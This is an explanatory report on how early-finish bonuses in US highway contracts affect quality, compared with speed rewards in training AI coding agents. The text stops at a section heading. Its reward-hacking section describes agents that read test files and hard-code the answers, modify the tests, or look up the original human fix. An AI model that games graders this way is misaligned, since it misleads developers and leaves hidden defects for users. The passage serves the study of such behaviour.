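# Rewarding speed in AI agents without losing quality: evidence from highway contracts

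## Early-finish bonuses on roads and speed rewards in AI training

Highway agencies in the United States often offer a builder a set sum for each day a road or bridge opens early, and charge the builder for each day it opens late. Developers of AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools) do something similar in training by giving a higher score to an agent that finishes in less time or with less text. Both the agency and the developer want fast, sound work, but they can measure speed as soon as the work is delivered, while quality is harder to observe. A bridge can carry traffic for ten years before a bad joint shows, a program can run for months before someone enters the input that breaks it, and some faults are never found. The agency or developer therefore settles the speed bonus long before it knows whether the work was good.

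### Why a highway agency pays for time

The argument for paying contractors to finish sooner is that drivers bear the delay when a lane of a busy road is closed, and they have no contract with anybody. In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, Bajari and Lewis (2009) illustrate the loss with US 101, a highway through Silicon Valley with more than 175,000 commuters a day. If roadworks delayed each commuter by 30 minutes in each direction, the loss would be 175,000 hours a day, or $1.75 million at $10 an hour. At the time, contractors in California who missed their deadlines, which were fairly generous, paid damages of at most $40,000 a day. The half-hour delay is an assumption, but even a three-minute delay in each direction would cost drivers more than four times the maximum damages.

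Contractors' own costs depend on how long a job takes. Bajari and Lewis assume that every job has a cheapest duration, presumably close to the agency engineers' estimate, and that going faster costs more because the contractor has to work at an inefficiently large scale. That cheapest duration need not be the one that would suit drivers.

Agencies estimate the drivers' loss as a daily sum called the road user cost. *Work Zone Road User Costs*, a 2011 manual from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), defines it as the additional cost that motorists and the wider community bear because of the work. Its worked example is an imaginary six-lane urban interstate where a crew closes one of the three northbound lanes around the clock. The two remaining lanes can carry 2,554 vehicles an hour. Between eight and nine in the morning, 3,610 arrive, a queue forms, and each driver loses about 25 minutes.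 In the middle of the night, the loss is about 20 seconds. The delay totals roughly 10,200 vehicle-hours a day. The manual values an hour at $19.85 for a car on a local personal trip, so the delay would cost about $200,000 a day if every vehicle were such a car. The agency does not pay this cost or include it in its budget, but FHWA treats it as a stand-in for the public's interest when an agency makes decisions.

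For decades the federal government refused to help pay bonuses for early finishes. FHWA (1989), in an advisory to the states, traces the ban to a 1927 reading of a statute that limited the federal share to the value of labor and materials. By the 1970s the reasoning was that the government should not have to pay extra just to get a project early. FHWA lifted the ban in July 1984, partly because of experimental projects that it judged cost-effective. The advisory defines an incentive/disincentive clause as one that pays the contractor a set sum for each day that critical work finishes ahead of schedule and deducts a set sum for each day it finishes late. Road user cost is a main component of the daily sum. Liquidated damages, the ordinary late charge found in all these contracts, are mainly meant to recover the agency's own extra costs when a job overruns.

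In January 2002, a gasoline tanker crashed and burned under an interstate bridge in Birmingham, Alabama, and the steel girders above it sagged about three meters. According to *Helping Roadway Contractors Fulfill Public Expectations* (Bergeron, 2006), the state estimated that closing the southbound lanes cost road users $90,000 a day. It allowed 90 days for a replacement and offered a bonus of $25,000 for each day saved. The contractor took 37 days and earned an extra $1,325,000. The state could count the 53 days saved as soon as the bridge opened, but any faults the pace had left in the concrete would have to be found by inspectors or show up in later years.

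### Who designs, builds, inspects and accepts a road

FHWA's *Design-Build* describes the conventional arrangement, design-bid-build, in which a state's transportation department designs the project, in-house or with outside help, then invites bids and usually hires the lowest bidder. Bajari and Lewis describe the process at Caltrans, the California department. A design engineer draws up the plans, estimates the cost and the number of working days, and specifies how many lanes the contractor may close and at what hours. Bidders post a bond worth 10% of their bid, which they forfeit if they win and then fail to complete the job. The winner plans the sequence of activities and builds, while the project engineer randomly checks the materials and compares the work with the plans. On completion, the contractor receives the bid amount less any damages for lateness.

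Under design-build, one team handles both design and construction. FHWA's *Beyond Bid-Build* counts 49 states whose laws allow this, some only in limited cases. FHWA also warns that lowest-price bidding itself affects quality, because a bidder who tries too hard to be cheapest may underestimate the work. A speed bonus is therefore often added to a contract that already gives the builder a reason to cut costs.

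Both the contractor and the state test the materials that go into a road. For federally aided projects on the National Highway System, the rules are in the federal regulation *Quality Assurance Procedures for Construction* (eCFR). The contractor is responsible for quality control, which covers everything it does to make the work meet the contract. The state must then validate the quality with verification tests, which must be performed by its own staff or its agent, not the contractor. Samples must be random, with every part of a batch equally likely to be selected, so the contractor cannot predict where samples will be taken. The state may consider the contractor's test results in its decision only if its own separate samples confirm them. Another program, independent assurance, checks the testers and their equipment. Because the state tests only samples, it leaves most of the material untested.

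The timing of inspections also matters, because nobody can see how reinforcing steel lies once a crew has poured concrete over it. Federal guidance in *Quality Assurance* therefore calls for inspectors to examine both the finished product and the component materials when the crew places or installs them.

Acceptance is the step at which the owner takes over the work, and it ends much of the contractor's liability. States write their own terms, while the terms for federal purchases are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under FAR's *Inspection of Construction* (1996), a standard clause for federal construction contracts, the contractor must run its own inspection system, the government may test the work at any reasonable time before acceptance, and the contractor must normally correct faulty work without charge. The government can also tear out finished work to inspect it. If it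 finds a material defect that is the contractor's fault, the contractor pays for the inspection and the repair. If the work is sound, the government pays and grants extra time for any delay it caused. Acceptance is final except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and the government's rights under any warranty.

A hidden defect is a fault that the inspection or test at delivery does not reveal. For example, a weld between two steel plates in a bridge may look even on the surface but have a gap inside where the metal never fused. An ultrasonic test, which sends sound through the steel and records the echoes, would show the gap, but the crew is behind schedule, so it skips the test and paints the joint. The inspector sees fresh paint, the agency accepts the bridge and pays the bonus, and passing trucks load the flawed joint for years. FAR's *Quality Assurance* classifies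 such products as complex items, meaning that their quality is not wholly visible in the finished article and someone has to establish it progressively, through measurements and tests during the work.

The legal term "latent defect" is narrower, covering only faults that a reasonable inspection could not have discovered. Cohen Seglias, a law firm, cites a 1973 ruling that a defect was patent, the opposite of latent, because the buyer could have found it "without undue effort". The gap in the weld is a hidden defect because nobody found it at delivery, but if an ordinary test would have exposed it, an owner who accepted the bridge might have trouble claiming for it later.

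### How an agent learns from a score

Coding agents are the clearest example on the AI side. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, describes the parts of one. The agent starts with a written task, such as a bug report, and an environment, in this case a codebase and an isolated container for running programs. The agent is built around a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Some of the tokens it writes form tool calls, which open a file, search the code for a name, or run a command. The environment returns a result, the model reads it and writes the next action, and the cycle repeats, a few times for an easy task and sometimes hundreds of times for a long one.

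One complete attempt of this kind is called a rollout. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), the agent ends each turn with either a tool call or a finish action, which submits the answer and ends the attempt. The agent therefore decides when to stop, and so how much to check first.

A grader then scores the rollout, and that score is the reward. The grader may be a set of tests, a program, another model or a person. Sometimes the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a known one. Cursor's reward reflects how correct and concise the code is and how well it follows good engineering practice.

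Reinforcement learning is the procedure that turns these scores into changes of behavior. What the model does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and for any given setting of the weights each possible rollout has some probability. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the quantity that training tries to increase as

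$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\tau$ for a rollout, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. This is the average reward the model would earn over a very large number of attempts. Nobody can list every possible rollout, so training works from samples. Cursor's system picks a problem, runs a group of attempts at it, and updates the weights according to the quality of the solutions.

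Suppose four attempts at one task earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average of 0.5, which gives 0.5 for the first two and -0.5 for the other two. The update makes the actions in the first two attempts more probable and those in the other two less probable. Over many updates, behavior that tends to accompany high rewards becomes more frequent.

As Shen and colleagues point out, the basic procedure assigns one number to the whole rollout and credits every action in it equally, whether or not the action contributed. If the first successful attempt ran a careful set of extra checks and the second ran none, training reinforces checking and not checking by the same amount. If we subtract 0.1 from the first attempt's reward for the time its checks took, the rewards become 0.9, 1, 0 and 0, the average drops to 0.475, and the advantages of the two successes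 are 0.425 and 0.525. Training still reinforces both attempts, but it reinforces the one without checks more.

Developers have commercial reasons to want such a deduction, since every token takes computation that somebody pays for and the user waits while the model writes. Cursor counts the time and resources an answer takes as part of the experience it is trying to improve. It also wants the effort to fit the job, because someone who asked for a one-line fix notices each extra step more than someone who started a task with hundreds of tool calls. Its reward therefore includes a length penalty that rises with the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout. A length penalty is one kind of speed reward, which is any part of a training reward that favors less time, fewer tokens or fewer steps. If the grader scored only the result, nothing in training would directly favor a short rollout over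 a long one that reached the same result, much as a plain construction contract gives the builder little reason to reduce delays for drivers.

### Reward hacking, and what the two fields have in common

Graders make mistakes, and training can amplify behavior that exploits them. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the reward's designers did not intend. Suppose an agent must write a program that gives the day of the week for any date, and the grader tests the program on five dates. If the agent can open the test file, it can write a program containing a table of those five dates and their answers. The program passes every test but fails on almost any other date.

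*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists other ways to pass the tests, including looking up the original human-written fix and modifying the tests themselves. In all these cases the tests show that the code passes, but not how the agent got it to pass. Researchers sometimes get around this by building tasks where passing is itself evidence of cheating. The experiments in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) use coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by hacking the tests or writing special cases for them.

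Reward hacking and hidden defects overlap, but either can occur alone. A program that really calculates weekdays but gets certain leap years wrong has a hidden defect if the five test dates don't reveal the error, though no hacking took place. The table of five answers is a hack that also leaves a hidden defect. If a reviewer finds the table before accepting the work, it is still a hack, but the defect is no longer hidden.

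According to the foreword to *Time-Related Incentive and Disincentive Provisions in Highway Construction Contracts* (Fick, Cackler and colleagues, 2010), highway agencies were under increasing pressure to shorten projects, and many had turned to time-related bonuses and charges. The foreword lists the effect on the quality of the finished project among the things that people needed to understand better. Developers who add speed rewards to AI training now need to understand how those rewards affect quality, and they can learn from the highway record. How has early-completion pay affected the quality, safety and hidden defects of roads and bridges? Which contract terms protect quality, and what does this imply for training agents?

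The last part does not follow automatically from the others, because contractors and models respond to incentives differently. A contractor reads the terms, works out what a day is worth, and can lose money or future work if a fault is discovered. Training uses a score to change a model's weights, with no contract or payment, and the resulting habits can persist after the scoring stops.

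## How early-completion contracts work and how much time they save

In an incentive/disincentive clause, a highway agency sets a target date, a daily sum and an event that stops the clock. Under FHWA's *Incentive/Disincentive (I/D) for Early Completion* (1989), the advisory issued after the federal ban on bonuses ended, the clock starts when the work begins to affect traffic and normally stops when drivers can use the road without restriction. A contractor may therefore be able to fabricate steel before the clock starts, and put up signs or clean the site after it stops. A bonus with this trigger is an accepted-for-traffic bonus, which the contractor earns by opening the road, even if the state has not yet accepted the whole job.

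The daily sum starts from the road user cost, which in FHWA's 2011 manual covers drivers' delay, vehicle operating costs, crashes and emissions. Engineers add the state's daily costs for inspection, traffic control and detours, but leave out lost trade at nearby businesses. They may adjust the total downward but not upward. The result must be low enough that the public gains more than it pays, and high enough to interest a contractor. If no figure meets both conditions, FHWA advises against using the clause. The bonus rate generally equals the late charge and should not exceed it.

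FHWA prefers contracts that count calendar days. When a contract counts working days, the state's project engineer has to decide whether each day counts against the contractor, and FHWA found that this put engineers under undue pressure and caused needless conflict.

### Interim dates, no-excuse bonuses and lane rental

An agency can set daily bonuses and charges for an interim date, such as the reopening of one ramp, as well as for the end of the job. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Incentives/Disincentives* allows both. A contractor could then earn a bonus for reopening the ramp early and still pay a charge for finishing the rest late.

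A no-excuse bonus is a lump sum for finishing by a fixed date. The Florida clause in FHWA's *Example Specifications for Bonus* ties the payment to a "Bonus Completion Date" and combines it with a waiver of the contractor's claims. The date doesn't move even if something outside the contractor's control delays the work. This spares the agency arguments about who caused a delay, but a contractor that misses the date by one day loses the whole bonus. With a $1 million lump sum, that day costs the contractor $1 million, compared with $30,000 under a contract that sets a rate of $30,000 a day.

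Under lane rental, the contractor pays a fee for each day, or in some contracts each hour, that it keeps a lane closed. The fee applies from the first closure, so the agency doesn't have to set a target date, which could be too early or too late. Many California contracts have a related charge for reopening lanes late, which averages $4,000 for a 15-minute delay.

The National Academies' *Results for the E-mail Interview Form*, an appendix to the report by Fick and colleagues, shows how widespread these contract forms had become by 2010. Bonuses tied to a completion date and A+B bidding had each been used by more than 90% of the state agencies that replied to the survey. Fifty-nine percent had used lane rental, and nearly a third had used interim dates. Most agencies still used these terms only on selected projects, as FHWA recommends.

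### Bidding on time as well as price

With an ordinary incentive/disincentive clause, the agency's engineers set the target date without knowing how fast each contractor can work. A+B bidding makes contractors compete on the date. Each one bids a price, A, and a number of days, B, and the agency ranks the bids by

$$\text{score} = A + B \times (\text{road user cost per day}).$$

The bid with the lowest score wins, where the score is the price plus the road user cost for the number of days bid. Suppose the agency sets the road user cost at $30,000 a day. One contractor bids $10.0 million and 100 days, for a score of $13.0 million. Another bids $10.4 million and 80 days, for a score of $12.8 million. The second contractor wins although its price is $400,000 higher, because the 20 days it saves are worth $600,000 to drivers. The agency pays it $10.4 million, since the score is used only to pick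 the winner.

The 80 days then become the target. If the contract also includes a bonus of $30,000 a day, a contractor that finishes in 70 days earns another $300,000, and one that takes 90 days loses the same amount. Finishing ten days early saves drivers $300,000, so the contractor receives the entire value of the extra speed. For the public to keep some of that value, the agency has to set the bonus below the road user cost.

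If the late charge is lower than the daily cost used for scoring, a contractor can gain by bidding fewer days than it expects to take. Caltrans set the charge that low in some of its first A+B contracts, and Bajari and Lewis report that contractors responded by bidding just one day. Suppose the late charge in the example is only $20,000 a day, while the daily cost is $30,000. A contractor that plans to take 80 days but bids one improves its score by 79 times $30,000, or $2.37 million, so it can raise its price by that much and keep the same score. When it finishes 79 days late, it pays $1.58 million in charges and is still $790,000 better off than if it had bid 80 days. In AI training, this is called reward hacking. Caltrans has since set the late charge equal to the daily cost in the score and kept the bonus lower, so a contractor does best by bidding the number of days it expects to take.

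FHWA first allowed A+B bidding as an experiment in 1985. According to Caltrans, FHWA stopped treating it as experimental in 1995, and California at first used it mainly for emergency-type projects.

### Time saved in California

Bajari and Lewis measured the effects of A+B bidding on California contracts from 2003 to 2008. (Their first working paper of 2009 has the same title but used Minnesota data, so a citation to that version may rest on different evidence.) The five Caltrans districts that used the method regularly had 79 A+B contracts and 603 standard ones. Caltrans kept A+B for large jobs on busy roads, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The average A+B job had an estimated cost of $22.3 million, against $5.3 million for a standard one. Bajari and Lewis therefore asked the districts how they chose which jobs to use A+B for, and compared the A+B jobs with standard jobs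 large enough to qualify. In the San Francisco Bay Area, that meant jobs planned to last more than 100 days, and elsewhere, jobs estimated at more than $5 million.

Winning contractors promised to finish in about 60% of the days that Caltrans engineers had estimated. Bajari and Lewis estimate that this was worth $6.4 million per contract to drivers, cautiously assuming that roadworks never delay anyone by much more than three minutes. The winning bids were 7% to 11% higher, or about $1.5 million, than they would have been under the standard contract design, so drivers gained several times the extra amount the state paid.

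The 40% is a cut in promised time, although contractors mostly kept their promises. In the abstract of the published 2011 version, Bajari and Lewis report that the work finished 30% to 40% faster. To check for poorer work, they compared the sums that Caltrans deducted from payments for late completion, substandard work and other breaches. Deductions were slightly higher on A+B jobs, but the difference was not statistically significant. These records cover only breaches that Caltrans noticed during the project, so a gap inside a bridge weld would not show up.

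In California, Caltrans scored bids using a daily rate well below the road user cost that theory suggests it should match. The rate averaged about $15,000, while Bajari and Lewis estimate that drivers lost about $51,000 a day on the same contracts. The Bay Area district based its rate on the formula for liquidated damages rather than on traffic. In the published version of their paper, Bajari and Lewis estimate a gain of nearly 22% of total contract value, or $1.14 billion, if Caltrans switched every contract from the standard design to an efficient A+B design, in which the daily cost in the score equals the drivers' loss. This estimate comes from a simulation that extends the results to many smaller contracts for which Caltrans rarely used A+B. A revised working paper puts the gain at 29%.

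Much of that gain is available cheaply. Bajari and Lewis estimate that the cost of saving one more day rises roughly with the cube of the number of days already saved, so if a contractor doubles its time saving, the last day is about eight times as expensive. In the working paper's simulation, contractors facing a daily cost equal to a tenth of the drivers' loss would finish in 76% of the estimated time, compared with 64% if they faced the full loss. Acceleration would cost an average of $44,000 a contract instead of $372,000, so the agency would get two-thirds of the time saving for about an eighth of the cost.

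Their explanation is that contractors can save the first few days by cutting spare time from their schedules, but have to speed up the work itself to save many more. Some Caltrans engineers worried that big incentives would make contractors "genuinely accelerate construction, rather than just trim excess fat". If speed harms quality, the harm is more likely to come from speeding up the work than from cutting spare time.

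Choi and Lee (2008) reached less favorable conclusions about A+B in California. *Technical Memorandum on Innovative Contracting Methods Implementation Studies* analyzed 1,372 projects in the state that finished between 2000 and 2008. Projects with incentive/disincentive clauses kept to schedule much better than the others, but their costs grew more because of frequent contract changes. The A+B projects ran badly over schedule, and their costs rose far above those of conventional projects.

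Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline. Choi and Lee measure changes against the original contract time, which in an A+B contract is presumably the time the contractor bid. If engineers estimate 100 days for a job, the winner bids 60, and the work takes 75, the job overruns its contract by 25% but finishes 25 days sooner than the engineers estimated. The disagreement over costs is harder to explain. Average cost growth was 24% on A+B projects and 26% on projects without time incentives, according to Caltrans figures in the National Academies survey.

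Researchers also disagree about whether contractors finish when they say they will. Gao, Zhang and Zhao, in *Uncertainty in Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives*, find that more than two-thirds of the California A+B contracts in their data finished earlier or later than the contractor had bid. They attribute this to surprises after the award, such as late supplies. The contractor then has to weigh the cost of catching up against the late charge. In their model, lane rental handles such surprises better because the contractor faces the same daily cost throughout. They estimate that lane rental set at the drivers' daily loss would cut the combined cost of construction and delay by 43% compared with A+B, although construction itself would cost more.

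### How contractors speed up

The California records show when jobs finished but not what the crews did differently. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) examines crews' work in Minnesota, where project engineers kept daily diaries of the hours crews worked and had planned, the weather and any delays. The study covers 466 contracts for bridge repair, construction or resurfacing between 1996 and 2005. The average contract was worth $1.2 million and allowed 37 working days. Contractors received no bonus for finishing early, and the standard late charge ranged from $75 to $3,000 a day depending on contract size.

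Even these modest terms affected when jobs finished. Of the jobs, 11% finished exactly on time, 55% early and 34% late. Bad luck on a building site varies smoothly from job to job, so without a deadline the finishing times should too, rather than cluster on one day.

Lewis and Bajari then tested whether crews worked longer days when a job turned out to be bigger than expected. They predicted the total hours and the hours per day from what they knew about each contract beforehand, then compared the errors in the two predictions. For each unexpected extra hour of work per allotted day, crews worked about five minutes a day longer than predicted, or eight minutes after allowing for differences between firms and between engineers. When the engineer did not count a day against the allotted time because of weather or other delays, contractors sometimes worked anyway to catch up.

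Jobs with higher late charges were also less likely to finish late. If the charge caused the difference, doubling it on an average contract would reduce the chance of a late finish by around 20%. Lewis and Bajari had no experiment to confirm this, and contractors may also have finished on time to protect their reputations. State engineers collected the charge on only 24% of the late jobs, since they often waived it once the road was safe to use.

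The study also simulates a lane rental fee equal to a tenth of the drivers' daily loss. The average job would take about 31 days instead of 38, and the net gain would be about $265,000 per contract, or more than a fifth of the contract's value. This estimate is less certain than the findings from the diaries because the Minnesota contractors had no bonus for finishing before the deadline, so their predicted response to one depends on the shape that Lewis and Bajari assume for the cost curve. Lewis and Bajari also assume that the quality of the road stays the same. They acknowledge that a contractor might cut quality to save time, but consider this less of a concern because a project engineer monitors the work and the state can claim against the contractor's bond. They add that stronger incentives would increase the need for monitoring.

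Contractors sometimes do much more than work a few extra minutes a day. In 2007, an explosion damaged a ramp in the MacArthur Maze, a large interchange near San Francisco, and the construction company C.C. Myers repaired it in 17 days instead of the estimated 50. According to the owner's explanation, recounted by Bajari and Lewis, the company worked with a steel fabricator to get girders quickly, planned the job so that crews could start before all the materials arrived, and ran 12-hour shifts around the clock. In another emergency, an early-completion incentive helped North Dakota repair landslide damage to Highway 22 more than a month ahead of schedule, which saved road users $2.5 million, according to *Contracting Strategies*.

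Practitioners describe the same methods on less dramatic jobs. The National Academies survey researchers also interviewed 42 agency and contractor staff in six states. Interviewees agreed especially strongly that contractors work longer hours and schedule their work better when there is a time incentive. Better scheduling need not harm quality, but FHWA warns that extended periods without a day off led to high turnover among construction crews and inspectors. An agency that pushes the pace too far can therefore lose the experienced people it relies on to catch mistakes.

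### Were the target dates too easy?

Before 1984, FHWA considered early-finish bonuses "susceptible to abuse", and a generous target date makes that abuse easy. If engineers set the target at the normal pace of work, a contractor can collect the maximum bonus without extra effort. The 1989 advisory defines normal pace as that of an average contractor working eight hours a day, five days a week. The target for a bonus should instead be based on a good contractor using extra workers and longer shifts, six or seven days a week. A crew that works ten hours a day, six days a week, puts in 60 hours a week rather than 40. If hourly output stays the same, a job that would take 120 calendar days at the normal pace takes 80. With a 120-day target, the contractor would earn 40 days of bonus for working at the pace the agency should have used to set the target.

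In *Incentive/Disincentive Provisions in Highway Contracts*, Arditi, Khisty and Yasamis (1997) compared 28 Illinois contracts with incentive/disincentive clauses to 29 without them, all from 1989 to 1993. Most of the contracts with the clauses finished on time or early, but the time savings usually came with higher project costs. Arditi et al. take the on-time finishes as support for the clauses, but contractors would also finish on time if the deadlines were easy to meet.

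Payout records give a better idea of how easy the bonuses were to earn. An FHWA survey from the 1980s found that half of the completed projects had paid the maximum bonus. Two decades later, 17 states gave the National Academies survey figures for their previous two fiscal years, and in 13 of those states at least three-quarters of the projects had earned the maximum. No state said that its projects typically ended in late charges. Choi and Lee cite studies in which contractors collected bonuses with little effort on 99% of projects that offered them, though that figure depends on how the studies judged effort.

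A high payout rate suggests that the targets were easy, because construction is full of surprises and more contractors should have missed demanding targets. It could also mean that the bonuses worked and contractors did speed up. But more than half of the states surveyed estimated durations mainly from historical experience, which largely reflects how long jobs take at an ordinary pace. And when contractors in California had to compete on time under A+B bidding, they offered to do the work in 60% of the time engineers had estimated. Some of that 40% reduction was real acceleration, but some was probably slack that a contractor with an ordinary bonus clause could have been paid for.

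Easy targets waste public money and make it harder to learn whether speed damages roads. A contractor that earns its bonus at an ordinary pace should build a road no worse than any other, so a study that counts the project as accelerated will understate the harm that rushing can do.

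## What early-completion pay does to pavement quality

Studies in Kentucky and Michigan have compared roads built under early-completion pay with similar roads built without it. The Kentucky study used tests made during construction, while the Michigan study tracked how the surfaces wore in later years. Neither found overall harm, but Kentucky's projects with time bonuses did worse on compaction, the test that haste is most likely to affect. The Michigan study suggests that roads built with bonuses last longer, but it relies on 15 pairs of projects and some doubtful projections.

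### How haste could weaken a pavement

Asphalt pavement is a mixture of stone and a sticky binder that softens when hot. A crew spreads it hot and drives rollers over it to squeeze out the air. As the layer cools, the binder stiffens and the rollers have less effect, so the crew has limited time to finish, especially on a cold night. If the paving machine gets too far ahead of the rollers, or the crew makes fewer passes to save time, too much air stays in the layer. Drivers would notice nothing on opening day, but water and oxygen then get in, the binder turns brittle and loses its grip on the stone, and the surface cracks or crumbles early.

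Concrete hardens as its cement reacts with water, and the reaction goes on for weeks. The crew has to stop the slab from drying out too soon and keep trucks off it until it is strong enough to carry them. A bonus for opening the road early makes waiting expensive. At $30,000 a day, a contractor that gives the concrete three more days to harden loses $90,000.

Neither the Kentucky nor the Michigan researchers measured curing or looked separately at paving done at night or in cold weather. Kentucky does have thousands of compaction measurements.

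### Compaction in Kentucky

*Evaluation of Current Incentive/Disincentive Procedures in Construction* (Rister and Wang, 2004) compared 26 asphalt projects that had time bonuses with 25 that did not. Kentucky put time bonuses and charges into about 32 contracts between 1999 and 2002. It paid $10.9 million in bonuses and collected only $21,500 in charges, so contractors nearly always beat their targets.

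The state adjusts a contractor's pay according to four properties of the asphalt. For each property, Rister and Wang counted the samples poor enough to incur a penalty.

| Property | Samples in the penalty range, projects with time bonuses | Samples in the penalty range, projects without |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt content | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| Air voids | 10.86% | 9.69% |
| Space between the stones | 12.05% | 12.10% |
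| Density | 18.57% | 13.49% |

Projects with and without time bonuses differed most in density, which the state measures on cores from the finished road as a percentage of the mixture's density with no air in it. Contractors received full pay for 92% to 93.9% and a bonus for 94% to 96%. Average density was almost the same, at 93.07% with time bonuses and 93.17% without, but the projects with time bonuses had more samples in the penalty range and fewer in the bonus range.

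Density is also the measure where an effect of haste should appear first, because it depends on how well the crew rolled the road. The asphalt content and the space between the stones depend mostly on the mixture that leaves the plant, and technicians test for air voids in a sample compacted by a laboratory machine rather than by the crew's rollers.

Rister and Wang consider the difference too small to matter in practice, although their test found it statistically significant. That result is doubtful because the test treats 9,567 density samples as independent, when samples from the same road share a crew, a mixture and often the weather. The study really compares 51 projects, so a few bad jobs could have produced the gap. The state's database also mixes cores from the middle of a lane with cores from the joints between lanes, where compaction is harder. Many of the projects with time bonuses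 widened interstates, which may have given them more joints.

On other measures, the projects with time bonuses did as well or better. Of these 26 projects, 21 earned a net bonus for their materials, compared with 14 of the other 25. In the 35 projects with roughness records, new surfaces were about equally smooth with and without time bonuses. Rister and Wang conclude that contractors in Kentucky were not sacrificing quality to earn time bonuses. That is a fair reading of the overall results, but they give little weight to the one test that measures how well the crew rolled the pavement. Contractors also had far more to gain from speed, since the largest time bonus was $5.3 million and the largest materials bonus was $95,000.

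### How Michigan estimated the life of a road

*Value Affect of Construction Incentive Payments on Pavement Performance* (Baladi and Leveret, 2009) measured damage with Michigan's distress index, which scores visible surface wear such as cracks. The state assigns points for the damage on each stretch of road, and the index is the average number of points per tenth of a mile. The study set the index to zero in the year of construction and defined a pavement's life as the number of years the index takes to reach 50.

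Michigan rebuilt a section of I-94 in 1995. Its score on the pavement index, where lower is better, was 0.1 that year, 2.7 after four years and 15.1 after eight. The state then repaired the concrete and ground the surface smooth, and by 2005 the score was down to 2.9. A low score can therefore mean that a road was well built or that someone has recently repaired it.

El-Gafy (2014), in *Evaluating the Financial Cost and Impact on Long-Term Pavement Performance*, used the index to compare projects with and without time incentives for the Michigan Department of Transportation. El-Gafy found 110 projects with time incentives, 76 of which used lane rental. Each needed to be matched with a project that had no time incentive but had the same route type (freeway or not), category of work, pavement material and type of quality bonus. Both projects also needed at least three years of records in which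 the damage increased. Only 15 pairs met these conditions.

Few of these roads had come close to an index of 50, so El-Gafy had to project when they would. For each road, the study fits a curve of the form

$$DI(t) = at^2 + bt + c,$$

where $DI$ is the distress index and $t$ is the number of years since construction, and then solves for the year in which the index reaches 50. For one project on I-96, the curve is

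$$DI(t) = 0.0571t^2 - 0.3063t + 0.451,$$

which reaches 50 after 32.3 years. The curve for its comparison road reaches 50 after 10.6 years.

Projected life averaged 18.30 years with a time incentive and 12.59 years without, and the road with the incentive had the longer projected life in 11 of the 15 pairs. El-Gafy reports a p-value of 0.05, meaning that a difference this large would occur about one time in 20 if the incentives had no effect, and concludes that the data support an improvement in long-term performance. In the 11 lane-rental pairs, projected life averaged 17.16 years with lane rental and 12.62 years without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.214).

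### How strong is the Michigan result?

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and this result is right at that threshold. An ordinary paired t-test on the 15 published differences gives a p-value of 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.2 years to a gain of 11.6 years. The result also depends heavily on individual pairs. Without the I-96 pair, the p-value rises to about 0.11.

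The projections are a bigger problem. Michigan awarded the I-96 contract in 2005 and El-Gafy's distress records end in 2011, so the 32-year estimate is based on at most six years of data. The fitted distress curve is at about 0.7 in year six and has to reach 50 by year 32. The curve has three coefficients, so it will pass exactly through any three readings, errors included. El-Gafy warns that the projected lives are longer than usual because real roads deteriorate faster as they age.

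Some of the comparison roads also seem to have started in worse condition. A newly built surface should have an index near zero, but in four of the 15 pairs the comparison road's curve begins above 16. One begins at almost 32 and reaches 50, the end of its projected life, in about four years. Two of these four roads have the same fitted curve, which suggests that El-Gafy used one set of data twice. The four pairs account for 72% of the total difference in projected life. In the other 11, the roads with incentives were projected to last only 2.2 years longer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

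Even a large and reliable difference might not be due to the incentives, because El-Gafy did not match projects by contractor, contract size or traffic. Agencies tend to use time incentives on busy roads, where they may also design a stronger pavement, attract better contractors and send more inspectors. Rister and Wang note that an agency usually has to add field staff to keep up with an accelerated job. But heavier traffic also wears out a road sooner, so it is hard to know which group had the advantage.

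El-Gafy matched the pairs by type of quality bonus, so they mostly show what happens when an agency adds a time incentive to a contract that already pays for quality. They provide little evidence about time incentives without a quality bonus.

### Did the Michigan crews hurry?

Speed can harm a road only if the crew works faster, and El-Gafy could not show that the Michigan crews did. In about 40 pairs with usable dates, projects with time incentives took an average of 17% longer than their contracts allowed, while the comparison projects finished 10% early. The difference was not significant (p = 0.29). One lane-rental job, which ran 961% over its contract time, accounts for most of the gap. Without it, the projects with incentives would have finished about 7% early on average. El-Gafy still describes a "strong trend" toward faster schedules, which the figures do not support with or without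 that job.

Like the California figures for A+B contracts, these percentages compare each job with its own contract time. If the incentive projects had tighter deadlines, work on them could have been faster than the percentages show.

Most of the pavement-life pairs tested incentives other than early-finish pay, such as lane rental, which rewards shorter lane closures even if the whole job doesn't finish sooner. Only four of the 15 incentive projects had a bonus for meeting a date. All four had longer projected lives than their comparison roads, by an average of nearly nine years, but the I-96 pair accounts for more than half of that advantage. One of the other three contractors earned a $950 bonus on a $4.9 million contract, and the remaining two appear to have paid charges instead of earning a bonus.

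El-Gafy's appendices give completion times for nine of the 15 incentive projects. Three finished early, three on time and three late. All three on-time projects and two of the late ones had longer projected lives than their comparison roads, but two of the three early ones had shorter projected lives. One of those two, a resurfacing job on US-131, took about a third of its contract time and had the shortest projected life of any incentive project, at 6.6 years. Nine roads are far too few to establish a pattern, especially with projections this uncertain, but they don't support the idea that finishing early makes a road last longer.

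There is better evidence that time bonuses speed up work in general. An earlier Michigan evaluation, which El-Gafy summarizes, covered 26 projects from 1998 and 1999. Pavement projects with early-completion bonuses took 19% less time than similar projects without them, even though the contracts without bonuses required a six-day week. Choi and Lee found that California projects with incentive/disincentive clauses also kept to schedule better than others. Neither analysis tracked the condition of the roads afterward. Researchers would need data on both construction speed and later condition for the same roads to learn how speed affects pavement quality. Among these studies, El-Gafy's nine projects come closest to providing that.

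### What agencies and contractors think

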